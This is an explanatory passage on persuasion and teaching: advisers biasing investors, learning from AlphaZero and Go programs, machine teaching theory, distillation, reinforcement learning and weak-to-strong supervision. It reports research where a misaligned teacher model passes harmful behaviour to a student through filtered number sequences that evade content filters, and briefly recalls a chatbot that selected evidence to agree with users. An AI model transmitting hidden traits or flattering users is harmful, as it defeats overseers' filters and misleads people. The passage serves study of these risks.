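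These conclusions assume that listeners don't invent models of their own or discount a model because the speaker is biased. Experiments partly support the theory. In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) gave pairs of participants the same ten-year record of a company's successes and failures. Both knew that the chief executive had changed once. One participant, the adviser, told the other, the investor, when the change happened and how likely success was before and after it. The investor then estimated the current chance of success. The experimenters paid some advisers for raising this estimate, some for lowering it and others for making it accurate.

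Advisers moved investors' estimates in the direction they were paid for, even when the investors knew that the advisers had no private information. Advisers often adjusted the date of the change and the earlier success rate to make a biased claim fit the record. When Barron and Fries varied the fit themselves, investors were more likely to believe the explanations that fitted better. In another treatment, investors saw the true process beside an adviser's version and chose the adviser's 49 per cent of the time. Advisers who had to compete with a well-fitting explanation made less biased claims. But telling investors about the adviser's incentives didn't bring the average estimate closer to the truth, and neither did a nudge or some private information.

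Aina and Schneider (2025), in *Weighting Competing Models*, tested how people combine two models when no adviser is trying to persuade them. A random draw decided which model produced the data, and participants saw the correct forecast under each. A third of their stated beliefs followed only the better-fitting model, 12 per cent followed only the worse one, and 8 per cent matched Bayes' rule. Another 18 per cent averaged the two forecasts regardless of which model fitted the data better.

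Someone who adopts whichever model fits the evidence better can become more confident whatever happens. Suppose a fund manager is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and an unskilled one has a good first year half the time. According to one model, 90 per cent of skilled managers have a good first year. According to the other, 90 per cent have a bad one, because they invest for the long term. After a good year the first model fits better, and the credence that the manager is skilled rises from 0.5 to 0.64. After a bad year the second model fits better, and the credence rises by the same amount. An ideal reasoner who considered the models equally likely would stay at 0.5 either way. In Aina and Schneider's experiment, people stated a belief for each of two possible signals, and in half of the pairs both beliefs moved in the same direction.

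Listeners are less passive than the theory assumes. *Causal Narratives* (Charles and Kendall, 2025) found that stories about cause and effect change people's decisions in ways that rational theory doesn't allow, but that responses vary widely because people also build their own causal models.

### Why openness helps and exposes the receiver

Ann and the investor each heard an idea, compared it with facts they already had, and changed their mind because it fitted them. A listener who refused to do this would be safe from the entrepreneur but would also learn nothing from Bob.

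Checking the fit doesn't protect the listener, because a speaker can search for something that fits. Suppose a speaker has the answers to 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no questions about each of ten past elections, and each answer matches the result by chance half the time. The probability that the answers to at least one question match all ten results is about 62 per cent. A listener can confirm the match in a minute, but it will predict the next election no better than a coin toss. The speaker has selected a pattern, just as the agreeable chatbot in an earlier section selected evidence.

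New cases are a better test. If the speaker states the pattern before the next ten elections, an accidental pattern has less than a one in a thousand chance of matching all ten. A listener can also ask how many other patterns the speaker tried. Neither test helps much with a single decision that can't wait, like the investor's.

### Ideas from machines

Game-playing programs have given people ideas that no human teacher had, and games make it possible to test whether those ideas are good. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (first circulated in 2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such ideas in the self-taught chess program AlphaZero. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguish the lines of play it prefers from inferior ones. They kept only patterns that another network could learn from example positions and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than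 of human games.

Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and finally tried to solve new positions. All four did better in the last stage than in the first. Four players are too few to show how well the method would work for others, or how much of the gain came from practice with unusual positions. The selection of concepts also favoured those that are easy to teach, so AlphaZero may have many others that people couldn't learn this way.

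A study of Go covers many more players but is not an experiment. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a later program to judge more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these became more strongly associated with good play. Because a program did the judging, players who imitated programs would score well whether or not they understood the moves. The timing suggests that the programs caused the change, but a historical record can't rule out other causes.

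A discovery can also disappear if the people who learned it don't pass it on. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (Levin Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on this, in which people learned strategies from earlier participants. Strategies discovered by a machine could survive among people if they were hard to find without help, possible to learn and clearly better than the alternatives. The wheeled suitcase meets all three conditions. An idea whose advantage shows only after years of use may not survive, because people may drop it before they see the benefit.

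## Teaching a learner of limited capacity

The grandmasters who learned ideas from AlphaZero studied positions that researchers had chosen for them. A teacher decides which examples to show, in what order and with how much explanation. The best choices depend on what the learner already knows and can take in.

### How few examples a teacher needs

Suppose a post-office trainee has to learn the weight limit above which a parcel costs more to send. There are 1,000 possible limits, one for each gram. A trainee who sees random parcels with their prices knows only that the limit lies between the heaviest cheap parcel and the lightest expensive one. It takes on the order of 1,000 parcels to narrow that gap to about a gram. A trainee who can choose which weights to ask about can halve the range each time, so it takes about log₂ n questions to find the limit among n possibilities, or about ten questions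 here. A teacher who knows the limit needs only two examples, such as a cheap parcel of 436 grams and an expensive one of 437. Two would still be enough with a million possible limits. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) use a similar example in *An Overview of Machine Teaching* to show how many fewer examples a learner can need when a knowledgeable teacher chooses them.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measure this saving with the teaching dimension. A concept is a rule that answers yes or no for every case, and C is the set of concepts the learner considers possible. For each concept c, let T(c) be the lists of labelled examples that fit c and no other concept in C. The teaching dimension is

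TD(C) = max over c in C of (min over τ in T(c) of |τ|)

where |τ| is the number of examples in the list. It is the length of the shortest sufficient lesson for the concept that is hardest to teach. The lesson must work for every learner whose beliefs fit the examples it has seen. This stops the teacher and learner from cheating with a code, such as a three-gram parcel that stands for the third rule on an agreed list.

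Some simple sets of concepts are very hard to teach. Suppose a learner knows that at most one of 1,000 sealed boxes is faulty. A teacher can show that box 412 is faulty by opening it. To show that none is faulty, the teacher has to open all 1,000, because any box left sealed might be faulty. The teaching dimension is therefore 1,000. If the learner knows from the start that exactly one box is faulty, the teaching dimension falls to 1. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever the teaching dimension has its largest possible value, one less than the number of concepts, removing a single concept brings it down to 1.

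Finding the shortest lesson can also be hard for the teacher. Each example rules out some wrong concepts, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out every wrong concept. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. A teacher can still get a fairly short lesson by always picking the example that rules out the most remaining concepts.

### Learners with little memory

Juba and Williams, in *Massive Online Teaching to Bounded Learners*, study learners that can store only s bits between examples, where each example consists of n yes-or-no features. They prove that if such a learner can learn a concept at all, some sequence of at most about n × s examples will teach it. With 20 features and 1,000 bits of memory, that is on the order of 20,000 examples, out of about a million possible ones. They conclude that, in principle, slow learning is always the result of bad teaching.

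The sequence has to suit the learner. A teacher who doesn't know how the learner works can show random examples instead, and the learner will probably make no more than about n × s mistakes before it has learned the concept. Roughly, this is because a learner with s bits of memory has at most 2ˢ possible states, and a state that misjudges a fraction ε of all cases has a (1 − ε)ᵗ chance of fitting t random examples. Once t is well above s/ε, probably no such state fits all the examples. The error rate after t examples is therefore at most about s/t, and these rates add up to roughly n × s over the whole course.

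Both results assume that the learner never contradicts an example it has already seen. This excludes most people, who forget lessons, and the restaurant-goer from an earlier section, who had three memory states and could return to a wrong opinion after hearing a correct one.

### Learners who ask why the teacher chose an example

A learner who knows that a teacher is trying to help can infer more from each example. Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths model this with two equations, which *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) sets out as

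P_teacher(e | c) ∝ P_student(c | e)^α

P_student(c | e) ∝ P_teacher(e | c) × P(c)

The teacher tends to choose an example e that makes the student believe the concept c, and a larger α makes the teacher more selective. The student applies Bayes' rule, taking into account how the teacher chooses. Since each equation depends on the other, the calculation starts with a teacher who picks at random among the examples that fit the concept, then alternates between the two equations until the results stop changing. Shafto and colleagues found that the result matches how people choose examples when they teach.

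Suppose at most one of three boxes is faulty, and the four possibilities are equally likely. A teacher who knows the answer opens the first box, and it is fine. A student who thinks the teacher picked a box at random gives "none is faulty" a probability of one third. But if one of the other boxes were faulty, a helpful teacher would probably have opened that one.

| Rounds of reasoning about the teacher | Belief that none is faulty (α = 1) | Belief that none is faulty (α = 2) |
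|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 45% | 65% |
| 2 | 49% | 85% |
| 3 | 50% | 97% |

If the teacher is selective enough, a student can learn from one box nearly everything that would otherwise take three. But if the person who opened the box didn't know which one was faulty, the student should still be only 33 per cent sure, and one who is 97 per cent sure is badly overconfident. A student who assumes that a lesson is complete also has less reason to explore what the teacher left out.

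This inference can be too demanding for a limited reasoner. The student has to work out what the teacher would have shown for each concept, which depends on what a simpler student would have concluded from each possible example. According to *Pedagogical learning* (2017), this makes the method hard to compute, and further levels of reasoning make it harder.

### When the teacher misjudges the learner

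A teacher can also expect a student to infer too much. The teacher may open one good box and stop, thinking the lesson is over, but a student who takes examples at face value remains at 33 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues show that even an accurate example can teach the wrong thing. Suppose a learner has to find the slope θ of a line through the origin, and the true slope is 2. The teacher shows the point x = 1, y = 2. A learner who fits the data as closely as possible gets the right slope. Another learner uses ridge regression, which penalises steep slopes, and minimises

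(y − θx)² + λθ²

With λ = 1, this learner estimates a slope of 1. To teach a slope of 2, the teacher has to show the point x = 1, y = 4, which is not on the true line. The first learner would estimate a slope of 4 from that point.

When the teacher doesn't know λ, no finite set of examples is certain to teach the slope exactly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the teacher can show a few examples, ask the learner for a prediction, and use the answer to estimate λ. Schoolteachers do something similar when they set a quiz to find out how a class is thinking.

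People who are confident in their teaching make such mistakes too. In *When teaching breaks down*, adults failed to teach a simple task to people who had never seen it, but reported high confidence that they had taught it well. Their examples were well chosen to correct the wrong ideas they expected learners to have, but did not address others that beginners found plausible. *Representational Alignment* (2024) argues that teachers must not only know their subject but also be able to put it into terms their learners can use, and that this may become harder for AI systems as their internal representations become less like people's.

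### Why help for beginners can hinder experts

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, attributes teaching failures to the limits of working memory. A beginner who solves an equation by trial and error has to keep track of the goal, the current step and several possible moves, which leaves little capacity for noticing the general method. A worked example shows every step of a solution, so the beginner doesn't have to search for one.

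In 1985, Sweller and Graham Cooper compared algebra students who alternated between studying worked examples and solving problems with students who solved all the problems themselves. The students given worked examples spent less time learning and later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors, but they had no clear advantage on problems with a different structure.

Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and others later found that guidance which helps beginners can slow down people who know more, which they called the expertise reversal effect. Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025) combined experiments on this effect in *A Cornerstone of Adaptivity*. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more assistance, by about 0.51 standard deviations, while those with more prior knowledge did better with less, by about 0.43. If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner given more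 help would outscore about 69 per cent of beginners given less, and the average advanced learner given less help would outscore about 67 per cent of those given more.

According to cognitive load theory, advanced learners do worse when given an explanation because they have to compare it with what they already know, which uses up working memory. They would not do worse if they could ignore it, so they lack what Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance.

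The main criticism of cognitive load theory is that researchers seldom measure load independently of learning. The theory distinguishes load from the subject itself, load from poor presentation, and effort that builds knowledge. Ton de Jong argued in 2010 that studies often ask learners for a single rating of mental effort, which can't separate the three. Researchers can then call extra effort useful if scores rise and wasteful if they fall, so the theory can explain either result. The expertise reversal effect doesn't depend on this explanation, since the evidence for it comes from test scores. To use the effect, a teacher still has to find out how much a particular pupil knows.

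### How distillation works

AI developers face similar choices when one model teaches another. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, usually because the student is smaller and cheaper to run. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the standard method in 2015. The teacher reads an input and gives each possible answer i a score zᵢ. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

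pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how evenly the probability is spread. The student then computes its own probabilities qᵢ for the same input, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

L = (1 − β)(−log q_y) + β T² Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first term compares the student's probabilities at a temperature of 1 with the correct label y. The second measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, with both at temperature T. The weight β balances the two terms, and the factor T² keeps the second from losing influence at high temperatures. Training repeats these steps for many inputs.

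Suppose the input is a photograph of a dog that looks a little like a wolf. Training adjusts each of the student's scores in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own probability.

| Answer | Student's probability | Adjustment from the label "dog" | Teacher's probability | Adjustment from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.60 | +0.40 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Wolf | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
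| Car | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.01 | −0.29 |

The label treats "wolf" and "car" as equally wrong, while the teacher's probabilities also show that the animal resembles a wolf. To learn this from labels alone, the student would need many similar photographs, including some of wolves. Estimating a probability of 0.09 with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 800 labels. A temperature of 2 raises the teacher's probability for "wolf" from 0.09 to 0.22, which makes the resemblance more prominent. The teacher's probabilities help the student only if they are reasonably accurate.

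Developers often can't use this method with language models, because companies may not reveal their models' probabilities and different models may split text into different tokens. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, describe the usual alternative. The teacher writes out its reasoning r and an answer y for each problem x, and the developers keep only the attempts with correct answers. They then train the student to minimise

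L = −Σ log P_S(r, y | x)

where P_S is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's text. Without the filter for correct answers, this loss would pull the student in the same direction on average as matching the teacher's probabilities, but with more noise. The student sees only one word at each point where the teacher may have considered several.

### Whether small students need simpler lessons

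A better teacher does not always produce a better student. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten student models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison was between students trained on solutions from a model that writes long reasoning with many second thoughts and students trained on short solutions from a model of the same size. Another was between students of a teacher with 72 billion parameters and students of a teacher with 3 billion. The students then took five mathematics tests. The results for the Qwen2.5 family of students were as follows.

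| Student's parameters | Long reasoning compared with short (points) | Large teacher compared with small (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| 1.5 billion | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| 3 billion | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| 7 billion | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| 14 billion | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| 32 billion | +13.7 | +6.5 |

Students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short reasoning, as did the two smallest students in another family, Llama. The evidence that they need smaller teachers is weaker, because both 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the large teacher. Some of the differences are also too small to mean much. One of the five tests has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer there raises a student's average by about 0.7 points.

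Li and colleagues suggest that small students know too little about the subject to follow complex reasoning. A small model already specialised in mathematics had less trouble with it, much like people with more prior knowledge in studies of expertise reversal. Mixing the data also seemed to help. With one long solution for every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9, against 43.4 for short solutions alone and 40.3 for long ones alone. A similar mix of solutions from large and small teachers scored 45.8, compared with less than 40 for either teacher alone.

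Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the experiment and added a comparison with the student's score before distillation, which Li and colleagues had left out. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse, so the original experiment had mostly compared how much different lessons harmed the students. The students had already been trained extensively to follow instructions and solve problems, and further training on another model's solutions may have disrupted what they knew.

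Another possible cause of the mix's benefit is that its training settings adjusted the student's weights only a tenth as often as ordinary distillation did. When Kajitsuka and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter student equally few adjustments in both cases, the large teacher's solutions alone worked at least as well as the mix. They didn't repeat this test with the 3-billion-parameter students, so a mix might still help smaller models.

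They then chose 15 reasoning tasks where a small student had more to learn, because the teachers' average score was more than 30 percentage points above the students'. This time they used every problem that each teacher solved, whereas Li and colleagues had kept only problems that both teachers in a comparison solved. Distillation consistently helped on 11 tasks in the comparison of large and small teachers, and on 10 in the comparison of long and short reasoning.

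The smallest students did better with the less capable teacher on 8 of those 11 tasks, but on only 2 of the 10. This problem, which researchers call the capacity gap, is therefore common but not universal when teachers differ in size. It mattered less when one teacher was much better than the other. On a task that involves closing brackets in the right order, the small teacher solved 49 training problems and the large one solved 90. Over three runs, students with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 13 per cent after learning from the small teacher and 50 per cent after learning from the large one. Most of this advantage disappeared when both teachers supplied solutions to the same problems, so the large teacher seems to have helped mainly by providing more examples.

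Most of the other results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, so small differences between teachers are unreliable. Unsuitable lessons can lower a student's score by much more. On an object-counting task, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 82 per cent before distillation and between 40 and 56 per cent afterwards, depending on the teacher.

### When a teacher is worth training

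In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Dan Busbridge and colleagues (2025) estimated how a student's performance depends on its size, its amount of training data and the quality of its teacher. They found that a better teacher can produce a worse student. They attribute this to a difference in learning ability between teacher and student, which depends on more than the number of parameters.

When the teacher already existed or would train many students, distillation gave better results than ordinary training on text for the same amount of computation, up to a limit that rises with the student's size. Beyond that limit, ordinary training catches up. Developers who need only one student and would have to train a teacher first usually do better to train the student directly. A teacher's main advantage is that it has already done work the student would otherwise have to do, so whether distillation is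 the better choice depends on whether that work is counted.

### Learning new solutions or finding old ones more often

A student model can also learn from trial and error. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems without being shown solutions, and a program rewards correct answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training lets models solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes.

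They gave each model k attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with probability p of success on each independent attempt solves the problem with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of two problems. After training, its chance is 90 per cent on the first and zero on the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5 to 45 per cent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, it would almost certainly have solved both before training, and now it can solve only the first.

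Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, they read solutions to the hardest problems that the original model solved on another test. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning.

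A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, by contrast solved more problems than the original model, however many attempts they were given. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can give a student new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning mostly makes it use the old ones more efficiently. But they tested only one distilled model, which also differed from the others in the amount and kind of training data, so distillation may not fully explain the result.

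In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia challenged the conclusion about reinforcement learning. They trained a model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and the trained model solved some problems that the original failed even with many attempts. This shows that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities in some conditions. But the original model had already learned from a teacher through distillation, so the experiment doesn't show that trial and error could have replaced the teacher.

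### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Students can also learn things that the teacher's examples don't seem to contain. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before training.

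The researchers also trained a teacher to behave badly. Even after they removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, the student gave harmful answers to about 10 per cent of a set of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of a normal teacher. A filter for harmful content would therefore not reliably stop this kind of transfer.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carry no message about owls that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues prove a result that helps explain this. Suppose the student's weights are θ and the teacher's are θ + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about Jd, where J is the table of how much each output responds to each weight. A small training step that brings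 the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes its weights by

ηJᵀJd

where η is the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

This can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's trait, even if the input is only a list of numbers. If the two models start from different weights, the difference between their outputs no longer comes only from the trait, and the argument fails. The proof also covers only small steps that train the student to match the teacher's outputs directly. It doesn't predict how strongly a trait will transfer during long training on sampled text.

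### Students who are abler than their teachers

Weak-to-strong training reverses the usual arrangement, because the student is more capable than the teacher. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a model of how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They then measured the share of the gap in performance that the student recovered:

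(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the student scores 72 but would have scored 80 with correct labels, the student has recovered 60 per cent of the gap (12 of 20 points).

A student can become more accurate than the teacher, as the post-office trainee shows. Suppose the teacher labels 1,000 parcels of different weights and gets a random 30 per cent of them wrong. The trainee knows that the correct rule is a single weight limit. The true limit fits about 70 per cent of the labels, while a limit that is wrong by 200 grams fits only about 62 per cent. The trainee can find a limit close to the true one and price new parcels much more accurately than the teacher. But if the teacher's errors come from a scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy, the labels perfectly fit a limit that is 50 grams too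 low. The trainee will learn that limit and make the same mistakes as the teacher.

In the experiments, large students usually did better than their small teachers, by an amount that depended on the task. Burns and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 as the student and a model about as capable as GPT-2 as the teacher. When they added a loss term that reinforced the student's own confident answers, the student recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap on language tasks. With ordinary training, students recovered only about 10 per cent when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

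These students may have had an advantage that future systems will lack, because they had already been trained on a great deal of human writing about similar tasks. The weak teacher may only have had to show them which of their existing abilities to use. Future systems may also imitate human errors more easily than these students imitated a small model's errors, because human errors are common in their training text.
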